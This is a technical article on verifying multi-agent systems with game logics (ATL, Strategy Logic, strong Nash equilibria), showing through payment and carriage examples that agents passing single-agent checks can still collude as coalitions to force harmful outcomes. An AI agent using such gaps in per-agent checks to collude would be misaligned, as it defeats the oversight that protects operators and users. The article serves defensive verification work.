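# Checking single agents and checking coalitions: the complexity of verifying strategic properties of multi-agent AI systems

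## Models, strategies and the two questions a verifier can ask

A multi-agent system is a set of agents (programs, robots or other decision-makers) that act in a shared environment, where the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Formal verification decides whether a mathematical model of such a system has a stated property. Strategic properties concern what agents could bring about, or gain, by choosing their behaviour well. A verifier can ask about each agent alone or about a coalition, meaning a set of agents (possibly just one) that choose their strategies together.

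The distinction matters because agents can collude, meaning that two or more act together to serve their own goals against the purpose of the system. Checking agents singly is a smaller job, since a system of 20 agents has 20 single agents but 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions (2²⁰ − 1). How much checking single agents guarantees about coalitions, and how much computation checking coalitions takes, depend on what the agents observe and remember and on how compactly the designer describes the system.

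### Concurrent game structures

The usual model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. It is a finite model in which all agents act at once and their joint action determines the next state. It has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set of states;
- for each agent in each state, a non-empty set of available actions;
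- a transition function, which takes a state and a joint action (one available action for every agent) and returns exactly one next state;
- a labelling, which lists the basic facts that are true in each state, such as "the train is in the gate".

Because the transition function is deterministic, all uncertainty about the next step comes from the agents' choices. If the real system also depends on a user, a network or a scheduler, the modeller represents that dependency as an additional agent. Systems in which agents take turns are a special case where, in each state, all agents but one have a single available action.

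*Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* (Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, 2010) gives a small example in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. Each robot can push or wait. The carriage stays where it is when both wait, and also when both push, because they push equally hard. When only one robot pushes, the carriage moves one position in the direction it pushes. The three positions are the states q0, q1 and q2, labelled pos0, pos1 and pos2.

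| Current state | Both wait | Both push | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| q1 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | q2 | q2 | q0 | q1 |

These twelve transitions, together with the labels, are the whole model.

The outcomes an agent can force depend on whether it moves at the same time as the others or can react to their moves. Alur and colleagues compare two structures in which a process controls a Boolean variable x and its environment controls a second variable, y. In the first, the environment picks y independently of the process's current move. In the second, the environment can also set y to the value x is about to take. Both structures generate the same sequences of states, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second. The possible sequences of states therefore do not determine what agents can force, so a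 verifier also needs a model of who can react to whom within a step.

### Strategies, profiles and outcomes

A strategy specifies which action an agent takes in every situation. A perfect-recall strategy maps each finite history of states to an action, while a memoryless strategy uses only the current state. In the carriage model, each robot has 2³ = 8 memoryless strategies and infinitely many perfect-recall ones.

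*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) represents a strategy as a finite-state machine, because a verifier cannot read a strategy written as an infinite table. Each internal state of the machine has an action attached to it, and a rule updates the internal state whenever the game moves. Such machines are enough for agents whose goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, defined below. All of this assumes that agents see the whole state of the game. An agent with private observations can use only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action wherever its observations are the same.

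A strategy profile assigns one strategy to every agent, so a profile and a starting state determine a single infinite sequence of states, called a run. A joint strategy for a coalition leaves the remaining agents free, so it can lead to different runs. Its outcomes are the set of all runs that can occur while the coalition follows it.

Suppose the carriage starts in q0 and robot 1 follows the strategy "wait in q0, push in q2". In q0, robot 2 can leave the carriage in place by waiting or move it to q2 by pushing. In q2, robot 2 can hold the carriage in place by pushing back or let it move to q0 by waiting. The outcomes are exactly the infinite sequences of q0 and q2 that begin with q0. The carriage never reaches q1, so robot 1's choice there doesn't matter.

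### The ability question

Temporal operators describe what happens along a run. For basic facts p and r:

- X p ("next"): p is true in the next state.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and in every later state.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or in some later state.
- p U r ("until"): r is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these operators make up linear temporal logic (LTL). Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds coalitions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in a state when coalition A has a joint strategy whose outcomes from that state all satisfy φ. In plain words, A can bring about φ whatever the others do. Here are some formulas for the carriage in q0:

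- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1, "robot 1 can make sure that the carriage eventually reaches position 1", is false. Whatever strategy robot 1 fixes, one possible behaviour of robot 2 matches it action for action, and then the carriage never moves.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, "robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 for ever", is true. The strategy "wait in q0, push in q2" does it.
- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X pos1, "the two robots together can put the carriage in position 1 at the next step", is true. Robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits.
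- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(pos0 U pos2), "together they can keep the carriage in position 0 until it is in position 2", is true as well, with the roles reversed.

Two extreme cases connect ATL with older logics. For the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ holds on every run. For the coalition of all agents, it means that φ holds on at least one run. Computation tree logic (CTL), a standard language for hardware verification, can express only these two cases. Alur and colleagues illustrate this limit with a shared-memory protocol whose designers wanted no processor to be permanently blocked from a memory cell. In CTL they could require only that processor a always has some possible future in which it reads and writes, and that future might need the help of every other processor. The stronger ATL requirement ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write) means that, at every point, a can get its access on its own.

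Formulas can nest, as that one does. Another example from the same paper concerns a railway crossing: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out_of_gate). It means that, at all times, if the train is outside the gate and has no permission to enter, the controller can keep it out. ATL requires a coalition operator directly in front of every temporal operator. The richer logic ATL* drops that restriction and so admits formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G F p, which means that A can make p true infinitely often. Checking ATL* formulas can take far more computation.

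Safety requirements often take the negative form ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm, which means that coalition A cannot force the system into the harmful state. It is easy to read too much into such an inability property, in two ways.

If A cannot force an outcome, it does not follow that the other agents can prevent it. From q0, robot 1 cannot force the carriage to be in position 0 at the next step, because robot 2 might do the opposite of whatever robot 1 does. But robot 2 cannot keep the carriage out of position 0, because robot 1 might do the same as robot 2. Alur and colleagues give a five-state game with the same pattern, and note that it disappears in turn-based structures, where either a coalition can force an outcome or the remaining agents can prevent it.

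The other mistake matters more for collusion. "Whatever the others do" includes the others doing all they can to obstruct the coalition. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this kind of analysis as worst-case reasoning about sure wins, roughly what game theory does for two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss. The worst-case assumption is cautious when checking that a coalition can do something but generous when checking that it cannot, because ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm rules out only a strategy that guarantees harm whatever the others do. For example, robot 1 cannot force the carriage into position 1, but if robot 2 always waits, robot 1 can get it there with a single push.

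### The deviation question

The verifier can instead start from a strategy profile, which describes how the agents are expected to behave, and ask whether A would gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Answering this requires a definition of gain. In the simplest version, each agent has a goal, written as an LTL formula, and is better off on runs that satisfy it. Other versions give agents numerical payoffs.

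A profitable deviation is a change of strategy by one agent or a coalition that makes every member better off. Two kinds of stability follow:

- A profile is a **Nash equilibrium** if no single agent has a profitable deviation while the others keep their strategies.
- A profile is a **strong Nash equilibrium** if no coalition of any size has a profitable deviation while the others keep their strategies.

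A profile σ is a strong Nash equilibrium if no non-empty coalition C has a new joint strategy σ′_C such that every member of C strictly prefers the run of (σ_−C, σ′_C) to the run of σ, where σ_−C denotes the unchanged strategies of everyone else. Restricting C to single agents gives the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Every strong Nash equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not strong, because two agents may both gain by changing strategy together when neither gains by changing alone.

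A deviation is profitable only if every member of the coalition gains, so it does not count if one member gains and another only stays as well off as before. A scheme in which the winner pays a helper counts only if the payoffs in the model include the payment.

The carriage example shows that the two questions can have different answers. Let robot 1 have the goal F pos1, let robot 2 have a goal that every run satisfies, and take the profile in which both robots always wait in q0. Robot 1 cannot force its goal, so an ability check finds no winning strategy for it. But if robot 2 keeps waiting, robot 1 gains by pushing instead, so the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium.

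The two questions are connected in one direction. If a coalition can force a run that satisfies all its members' goals, and the present run satisfies none of those goals, then the coalition has a profitable deviation, because its forcing strategy works against any strategies the others use, including their present ones. The carriage example shows that the converse fails. Game theorists also study an intermediate notion, the core, in which a coalition's deviation counts only if it benefits its members however the others respond.

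ATL expresses the ability question directly. It cannot in general express the deviation question, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always lets the remaining agents do anything. The language has no way to hold their strategies fixed while A tries out another. Strategy Logic does, because it has variables that stand for strategies. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, write the existence of a Nash equilibrium for agents 1 to n with goals ψ₁ to ψₙ as follows:

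⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩(1, x₁) … ⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩(n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ ( ⟨⟨y⟩⟩(i, y)ψᵢ → ψᵢ )

Here ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", and (i, x) means "agent i plays x". The first part picks a strategy for each agent. The second part requires, for each agent i, that if i could achieve its goal by switching to another strategy y while everyone else keeps theirs, then the original strategies already achieve that goal.

The limit on ATL can be proved, and it also applies to ATL*. Two structures are bisimilar if they start in states with the same labels and every step in either can be matched by a step in the other, indefinitely. Bisimilar structures satisfy the same ATL* formulas. But *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) shows that, when strategies depend on the history of states, a Nash equilibrium can exist in one of two bisimilar structures and not in the other. So no ATL* formula can express the existence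 of a Nash equilibrium over all structures. A verifier that already has a particular strategy profile can still use ATL* to check it, by building the other agents' finite-state strategies into the model. This leaves a smaller game in which whether A can gain by deviating is an ordinary ability question.

The extra expressive power makes verification harder. Mogavero and colleagues' algorithm for full Strategy Logic runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but its running time grows faster with the length of the formula than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) extends the language to agents that cannot distinguish some situations from others.

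### Model checking and the size of the input

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula is true in a given state of a given model. The amount of computation this takes depends on the size of the input, and therefore on how the model is represented.

An explicit input lists every state and every transition, as the carriage table does. Such lists grow quickly with the number of agents. If each of ten agents has two actions, every state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, each with its own entry. An intermediate format still lists the states but describes the transitions by formulas about which agents take which actions.

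Succinct input gives the model as a short program or formula. With n Boolean variables, the model has 2ⁿ states. The carriage needs only two rules: add one to the position when robot 1 pushes alone, and subtract one when robot 2 pushes alone, wrapping around the loop. The same rules work for a loop of 2³⁰ positions (1,073,741,824 states), with the position stored in 30 Boolean variables.

The same method can have a different stated complexity depending on the input format. Bulling and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number N is prime by dividing it by every candidate up to √N, which takes polynomial time if the input is N tally marks and exponential time if N is written in binary. They also point out that a slow method does not prove that a problem is hard, because a different algorithm tests primality in time polynomial in the number of digits. A claim that checking coalitions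 is intractable therefore needs a proof about the problem itself, for a stated input format.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class groups yes-or-no problems by the time or memory they require as the input grows. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Some classes use an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from another class in one step. Jamroga and Penczek caution that these measures describe only the worst inputs of each size and ignore constant factors, though they usually give a good idea of whether a method will scale.

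The polynomial hierarchy contains problems with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". At its second level, Σ₂P covers questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y …?", and Π₂P covers questions of the form "for all x, is there a y such that …?". Δ₂P is polynomial time with an oracle for NP. The third level adds one more alternation, and Δ₃P is polynomial time with an oracle for Σ₂P. The ability question resembles the problems in this hierarchy because it asks whether there is one joint strategy that works against all replies.

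| Class | Problems in the class | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | An ordinary algorithm solves them in polynomial time. | Can one player force a turn-based game on an explicit graph into a target node? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. | Does some assignment of true and false make a Boolean formula true? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate. | Is a Boolean formula true under every assignment? |
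| Second level | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time given one choice and one universal reply, or with an NP oracle. | Can one set of variables take values that make a formula true for all values of a second set? |
| Third level | The same holds with one further alternation, or with a Σ₂P oracle. | Is there an x such that for all y there is a z that makes a formula true? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes. | Is a Boolean formula with any number of alternating quantifiers true? |
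| EXPTIME | An ordinary algorithm solves them in exponential time. | Can a coalition that sees everything force an outcome in a game given as a set of small interacting programs? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. | Is a Henkin-quantified formula true, where each "there is" variable may depend only on a listed few of the "for all" variables? |
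| P^NEXP | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXP. | In a list of Henkin-quantified formulas, each of which may use the truth values of earlier ones, is the last one true? |
| 2EXPTIME | An ordinary algorithm solves them in doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. | Is there a program that satisfies a given LTL specification on every sequence of inputs? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer on every input. | Does a given program ever halt? |

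Each class in the table, from P to 2EXPTIME, is contained in those below it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, but P is known to differ from EXPTIME, NP from NEXP, and EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME. So a proof that a check is EXPTIME-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, whereas a proof that it is NP-hard does so only if P and NP are different, as most researchers believe.

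## Why passing every single-agent check does not rule out collusion

A group of agents may be able to force a harmful outcome even if a verifier has found that none of them can do so alone, so the verifier still has to do the extra work of checking groups. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of systems built from several language-model agents and concluded that individually safe agents can fail together, in ways that local checks may miss. They class collusion as a structurally multi-agent effect because it concerns relations among agents.

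A check is sound for a property if passing it guarantees the property. It is complete if every system that has the property passes (a different use of the word from "NP-complete"). The single-agent check would be sound against collusion if the answers to these questions were yes:

- If ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩F harm is true for every agent i, is ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm true for every coalition A?
- Is every Nash equilibrium a strong Nash equilibrium?

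Both answers are no, as already noted for the second, and one small system is enough to show it.

### A payment that needs two agents

Three agents control a payment. In each round, every agent either presses a button or holds, and the system releases the payment if at least two press in the same round. The model has two states, "waiting" and "released", and never leaves "released". Four of the eight joint actions in "waiting" have at most one press and leave the state unchanged. The other four have two or three presses and lead to "released".

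Whatever strategy agent 1 follows, and however much it remembers, agents 2 and 3 could hold for ever. Then no round contains more than one press, and the system stays in "waiting". So no strategy of agent 1 guarantees a release, and ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F released is true. By symmetry, the same is true for agents 2 and 3.

If agents 1 and 2 both press in the first round, the system releases the payment whatever agent 3 does, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F released is true. The same holds for the other two pairs. Every pair therefore fails the inability check, although each agent passes it alone.

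The design works as intended. Banks use two-person rules so that no one person can move the money, and the single-agent check confirms that no one person can. The check does not cover what two people can do if they agree to press together.

Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, refutes the same inference with a one-round example that has two agents, where the outcome occurs only if both choose the same particular action. These two agents are the whole system, so saying that they can force the outcome means only that it is possible. The three-agent example is a little stronger because each pair can force the outcome even if the third agent tries to prevent it.

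Checking pairs as well does not solve the problem. Suppose a system of n agents releases the payment when at least k + 1 of them press in the same round, for some k smaller than n. A coalition of k or fewer agents cannot force a release, because everyone else might hold, but any coalition of k + 1 agents can. So for every size k below n, there is a system in which all coalitions of up to k agents pass the check and all coalitions of k + 1 fail. With 20 agents and a threshold of ten, a verifier could check all 431,909 coalitions of up to nine agents and find none that can force a release, although any of the 184,756 coalitions of ten can. A designer may have other reasons to think that only small groups could collude (see "Sound checks that avoid examining every coalition"), but cannot infer this from the results for small coalitions.

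### The same system with payoffs

To check for profitable deviations, we assign the agents payoffs for a single round. An agent that holds gets 0. An agent that presses gets 2 if the system releases the payment and −1 if it does not.

| Other agents who press | Payoff for holding | Payoff for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| One | 0 | 2 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |

Suppose all three agents are expected to hold. An agent that presses alone drops from 0 to −1, so "all hold" is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because two agents that press together each go from 0 to 2. More generally, if at least k + 1 agents must press for pressing to succeed, no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating from "all hold", since its members get −1 if they press and 0 if they don't. Any k + 1 agents can gain 2 each by pressing together.

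Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, calls a Nash equilibrium k-resilient if it withstands deviations by coalitions of up to k players, an idea that dates to Robert Aumann's work in 1959. By this definition, "All hold" is k-resilient but not (k + 1)-resilient. Halpern gives an example that closely resembles the payment system. Each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can do better by both switching to 1.

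Agents 1 and 2 can collude against "all hold" without trusting each other. Once they have agreed to press, either would fall from 2 to 0 by holding instead, so each has a reason to keep the agreement without any contract or threat. In some other games, colluders would gain by cheating one another, which makes their collusion less of a threat. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) describes a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium as one that has to withstand only self-enforcing coalitional deviations, roughly those that the deviating agents would not themselves want to depart from. "All hold" fails even this weaker requirement, because the agreement to press is self-enforcing. "All press" is a strong Nash equilibrium, since nobody can ever get more than 2 ("What has been tried on systems of AI agents" returns to collusion that is itself an equilibrium).

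Single-agent checks can also miss what a coalition could do when goals extend over time. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a game in which one player sets a variable p to true or false in every round and another player does the same with q. Both have the goal G(p ∧ q), which means that p and q are true in every round. If both players always keep their variables false, neither reaches the goal, and neither can reach it by changing strategy alone. They can reach it together by always setting both variables to true. The game has infinitely many bad equilibria of this kind.

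### What larger coalitions inherit

When agents see the whole state, ability is monotonic, meaning that if coalition A can force φ, so can every coalition B that contains A. The converse does not hold in general.

To prove it, take a joint strategy for A whose outcomes all satisfy φ, and give the additional members of B any strategies at all. Every run that can now occur was already a possible outcome of A's strategy, because those outcomes cover everything the additional members might do. So all outcomes of B's joint strategy satisfy φ. Wang proves this for a single round, and the same argument works for strategies over many rounds. It can fail under some definitions of ability for agents with private observations, as *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) points out and as "Agents with private observations and no memory" explains.

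A failed single-agent check therefore indicates a real danger. If agent 1 can force harm alone, every coalition that includes agent 1 can force it too.

Monotonicity also means that if a coalition cannot force an outcome, no smaller coalition within it can. A verifier who wants to know whether any group of suspect agents can force harm therefore needs only one check, on all the suspects together, and that check is sound and complete for this question. Suppose the suspects are 12 of a system's 20 agents, all from the same supplier. They can form 4,095 coalitions. If the 12 together can force harm, the answer is yes, because the full group is one of those coalitions. If they cannot, none of the smaller coalitions can either.

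A failed check on the full group does not show how few agents are enough. To find out, the verifier can go through the suspects one at a time, removing an agent whenever the rest can still force the outcome. In the payment system, the verifier starts with all three agents and removes agent 1, because agents 2 and 3 can still release the payment. It keeps both of them because neither can release it alone. After at most one further check per suspect, the verifier has a coalition in which every agent is needed. One pass is enough because, by monotonicity, an agent that a larger group needs is still needed after other members are removed. The result depends on the order of removal, so a different coalition among the suspects may be smaller.

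The shortcut has limits when the suspects are all the agents in the system. No agent is left to resist, so the payment system would pass only if no payment ever went out. Checking all the agents together is therefore useful for outcomes that should never happen, such as the deletion of an audit log, but not for outcomes that are legitimate when the right agents agree. For those, the designer has to decide which agents to trust.

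The shortcut also doesn't cover help from outside the coalition, because inability checks assume that outsiders will obstruct the suspects. If a release takes three presses, suspects 1 and 2 pass the check because agent 3 could withhold the third. But if agent 3 is an honest program that presses in every round because it detects nothing wrong with the invoice, the two suspects can trigger the release by adding their own presses.

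### Why the shortcut fails for deviations

The same method doesn't work for profitable deviations, because a smaller coalition may be able to gain even when the largest cannot. Every member must gain from the deviation, and a larger coalition has more members to satisfy.

If the payment system also includes an auditor that presses no button and always gets a payoff of 0, the coalition of all four agents has no profitable deviation from "all hold", because the auditor never gains. A verifier who checked only that coalition would approve "all hold", even though any two of the original agents can gain 2 each by deviating together.

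In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome can pass the check on each single agent and still fail the check on the pair. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection passes the single-agent check, but both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Mutual cooperation fails the single-agent check because either player gains by defecting alone, although no joint deviation makes both better off. If only one player defects, the other gains by defecting too. No outcome therefore passes both checks, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium.

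Checking every single agent and the whole group can still miss a profitable deviation by a smaller coalition. In Halpern's five-player game, when everyone chooses 0, no player can gain by deviating alone. The five cannot all gain by deviating as a group either, because no outcome gives more than two players a payoff above 1. But any two players can both gain by deviating together.

Whether the shortcut works depends on how the verifier defines a coalition's gain. Theorists have proposed several definitions besides the one used here. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* describes "super strong" equilibria, which must also exclude deviations that help some members and hurt none. Liu and colleagues add up the members' gains, on the assumption that members can share the proceeds. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) defines strong k-resilience, under which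 no member of a coalition of up to k players may be able to gain, even at the expense of other members. Halpern's five-player game separates the last of these from the others:

| A coalition's deviation counts if | Does a pair have one? | Do all five players together have one? |
|---|---|---|
| every member gains | Yes, both go from 1 to 2 | No, at most two players can gain |
| at least one member gains and none loses | Yes | No, when two players gain, the other three lose |
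| the members' total payoff rises | Yes, from 2 to 4 | No, the total is 5 at the start and at most 4 elsewhere |
| at least one member gains, whatever happens to the others | Yes | Yes, the same two players gain |

Monotonicity holds again under the definition in the bottom row. If a coalition has a deviation of this kind, a larger coalition can copy it while the additional members keep their old strategies. The run is the same, so the member who gained before still gains. One check on the largest coalition therefore covers all smaller ones, and passing it also rules out every deviation of the kinds in the other rows.

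Few profiles pass under the strong definition. When the coalition is the whole system, a profile passes only if it already gives every agent the highest payoff that agent gets in any outcome. In the payment system, "all press" meets that condition but "all hold" does not. No profile in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it. For single agents, the choice of definition makes no difference. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) notes that 1-resilience and strong 1-resilience are both equivalent to Nash equilibrium, and that the two notions differ for larger k.

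### Combining what separate agents can force

Monotonicity concerns one coalition inside another. For two coalitions C and D with no members in common, there is a second law, called superadditivity. If C can force φ and D can force ψ, then C and D together can force both φ and ψ. This holds because, when each coalition follows its own winning strategy, every resulting run is an outcome of both strategies and so satisfies both φ and ψ.

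The coalitions must be disjoint because a shared member might need to take two different actions at once. For example, an agent may be able to force either the left door or the right door open, but not both.

Superadditivity lets a verifier predict some collusion from single-agent results. Suppose a payment can go to account a, b or c. Agents 1 and 2 each strike one account at the same time, and agent 3 then picks from what is left. Agent 1 can ensure the money goes to a or b by striking c, and agent 2 can ensure it goes to b or c by striking a. Together they can send it to b, but neither can do so alone because the other might strike b. *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) studies this kind of partial control, in which a coalition can confine a variable to a set of values without being able to choose the value. A verifier who checked only whether each agent alone can send the money to b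 would find that neither can, and would miss that they can do it together. Checking which accounts each agent can exclude would reveal this.

The converse of superadditivity is false, because two agents can jointly force an outcome that does not split into parts that each can force alone. In the payment system, agents 1 and 2 can together force a release, but neither can force any part of one alone, since a lone press leaves the system unchanged. If the model recorded who had pressed in the last round, the ability would split. Agent 1 could force "1 has pressed", agent 2 could force "2 has pressed", and whenever both were true the payment would have been released. The verifier therefore needs to know how the agents' contributions combine, in addition to the single-agent results.

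Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models AI systems in which capabilities combine. Each agent holds a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce a new one. An algorithm starts from a given set and keeps adding whatever the rules produce until nothing changes. The smallest counterexample to the claim that safe agents remain safe together has two ordinary capabilities and a rule that produces a forbidden one from them. An agent with only one of the ordinary capabilities is safe, but two agents that hold one each can produce the forbidden capability by pooling them.

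Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about the phenomenon, and presents its application to AI agents as new. The model is simpler than a game because nobody can block a rule once its inputs are present. This makes no difference for the payment system, since an agent that holds cannot stop two others from releasing the money.

Single-agent checks can miss collusion only when some rules have more than one input. If every rule had a single input, anything that two agents could derive by pooling their capabilities would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, and the agent that held it could have derived the result alone. "When checking one agent is enough" covers this and other conditions under which single-agent checks are enough. Rules with several inputs seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from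 two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained steps that needed several earlier results at once. This figure measures how often tools depend on one another in this way, not how often agents collude, and for part of the data it relies on dependencies that a program inferred.

A dangerous group is minimal if it becomes harmless when any one member leaves. By monotonicity, a coalition can cause harm exactly when it contains a minimal dangerous group, so a list of these groups is enough to identify every dangerous coalition. Spera gives the corresponding criterion for pooled capabilities. For the payment system with three agents, the list consists of the three pairs. For 20 agents and a threshold of ten, it has 184,756 entries, and writing out such a list can take exponential space. Testing one candidate is easy in Spera's model, because the paper's fast algorithm can be run once on the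 candidate set and once on each set that results from removing a single element. The paper states that this testing problem is coNP-complete, but since the algorithm solves it, that would imply P = NP.

In one-round games, no law guarantees that a coalition cannot force an outcome just because smaller coalitions cannot. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, lists six conditions on what coalitions can force, including superadditivity, and reports a theorem that an assignment of powers to coalitions comes from an actual game if and only if it meets all six. None of the six provides that guarantee. For agents that see everything, passing the single-agent check is therefore necessary but not sufficient for safety from coalitions. The system is unsafe if any agent fails, but it may also be unsafe when every agent passes.

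## Agents that see everything: how the cost depends on the way the system is written down

When every agent sees the whole state, a verifier can use the same short algorithm to check what a single agent or a coalition can force. How long the algorithm takes, and whether coalitions take longer to check than single agents, depends on how the designer writes the system down.

### Working backwards from the outcome

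Alur and colleagues build the algorithm from an operation that looks one step ahead. For a coalition A and a set of states S, Pre(A, S) is the set of states from which A has a joint action that leads into S whatever the other agents do. With δ for the transition function:

Pre(A, S) = { q : for some joint action a of A, every joint action b of the others gives δ(q, a, b) ∈ S }

To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm is true, the algorithm works backwards from the harm:

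1. Let S be the set of harmful states.
2. Add to S every state in Pre(A, S).
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

After k rounds, S contains the states from which A can force harm within k steps. A cannot force harm from any state still outside S at the end, because whatever joint action A takes there, the others have some reply that keeps the system outside S. The same is true in the next state, and so on, so every strategy of A has at least one outcome that never reaches harm.

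For "always", the algorithm removes states instead of adding them. To find where A can keep p true forever, it starts with all the states where p is true and repeatedly removes any state that is not in Pre(A, S). A can forever keep the system within the set of states that remain. For "p until r", the algorithm starts with the states where r is true and adds only states where p is true. When formulas nest, it evaluates the innermost one first and treats the result as a basic fact.

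The algorithm also produces a strategy. Each state is added to S because of a particular joint action, and A can take that action whenever the system is in that state, so the strategy is memoryless. Bulling and colleagues point out that agents who see everything therefore gain nothing from memory for ATL formulas, although they can gain from it for ATL* formulas.

In the payment system, where a release takes two presses out of three, S starts as {released}. For agent 1 alone, the algorithm tests whether "waiting" is in Pre({1}, {released}). Whether agent 1 presses or holds, the other two can keep the system in "waiting" by holding. Step 2 therefore adds nothing, and the algorithm stops with ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F released false in "waiting". Agents 1 and 2 have four joint actions, and if both press, the system moves to "released" whatever agent 3 does. The algorithm therefore adds "waiting" to S, adds nothing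 in the next round, and stops with ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F released true in "waiting".

The version for "always" shows who can block the payment. Agents 1 and 2 can keep the system in {waiting} forever by both holding, because agent 3's press alone is not enough. Agent 1 cannot do this alone, because the other two can both press, so the algorithm removes "waiting" and S becomes empty. Any pair can therefore force a payment or block it, while a single agent can do neither.

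### A full table of transitions

An explicit table has one entry for each joint action in each state, so "waiting" has eight. To compute Pre for agent 1, the algorithm sorts these entries into two groups of four, one for each of agent 1's actions, and looks for a group whose entries all lead into S. For agents 1 and 2, it sorts them into four groups of two, and for all three agents, into eight groups of one. It reads the same eight entries each time, so a coalition takes no more work than a single agent.

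Alur and colleagues prove this in general by turning the system into a game between two players who take turns. Player 1 picks a joint action for the whole coalition, and player 2 then picks the reply for everyone else. If the table has m transitions, the size of the new game is at most proportional to m, whichever coalition the verifier is checking.

A standard method then solves the game in linear time. For each joint action of the coalition, it keeps a count of the replies that do not yet lead into S. When a state joins S, the method lowers the count of each joint action that can lead there. When a joint action's count reaches zero, the state where the coalition can take it joins S too. The method processes each transition only once per subformula, so the total time is O(m·ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the formula.

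The problem is P-complete even when the coalition is a single agent. The hardness proof uses the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p in a turn-based game, where a is one player.

With a full table, a verifier can check every coalition separately in time polynomial in the size of the input. If some state gives each of k agents two or more actions, that state alone needs at least 2ᵏ entries, so the system has more transitions than non-empty coalitions, and checking them all takes O(m²·ℓ) time. For example, 20 agents form 1,048,575 non-empty coalitions, and the table has at least 1,048,576 entries. Turn-based systems are an exception, because their tables can stay small while the number of coalitions doubles with each new agent. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) uses the same count to build a circuit for one-step checks that has a separate part for every coalition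 but is still polynomial in the size of the table.

### When the number of agents can grow

Linear-time checking can still be slow, because the table can have n·dᵏ entries for n states and k agents with up to d actions each. Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard* therefore gives the running time as O(n·dᵏ·ℓ), which is exponential in the number of agents. CTL avoids this problem because its models record only which states can follow which, and n states form at most n² such pairs.

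One remedy is to describe groups of similar agents together. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) assigns each agent a role in each state, and the role determines the agent's available actions. If agents in the same role are interchangeable, a table needs to record only how many of them take each action. For 20 such agents who can each press or hold, the table has 21 rows per state instead of 1,048,576.

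Another remedy is to keep the list of states but replace the table with rules. In the format that Laroussinie and colleagues call implicit, each state has an ordered list of conditions on the agents' actions, each paired with a next state. The system moves to the state paired with the first true condition. For "waiting", the list could send the system to "released" if agents 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 press, and otherwise keep it in "waiting".

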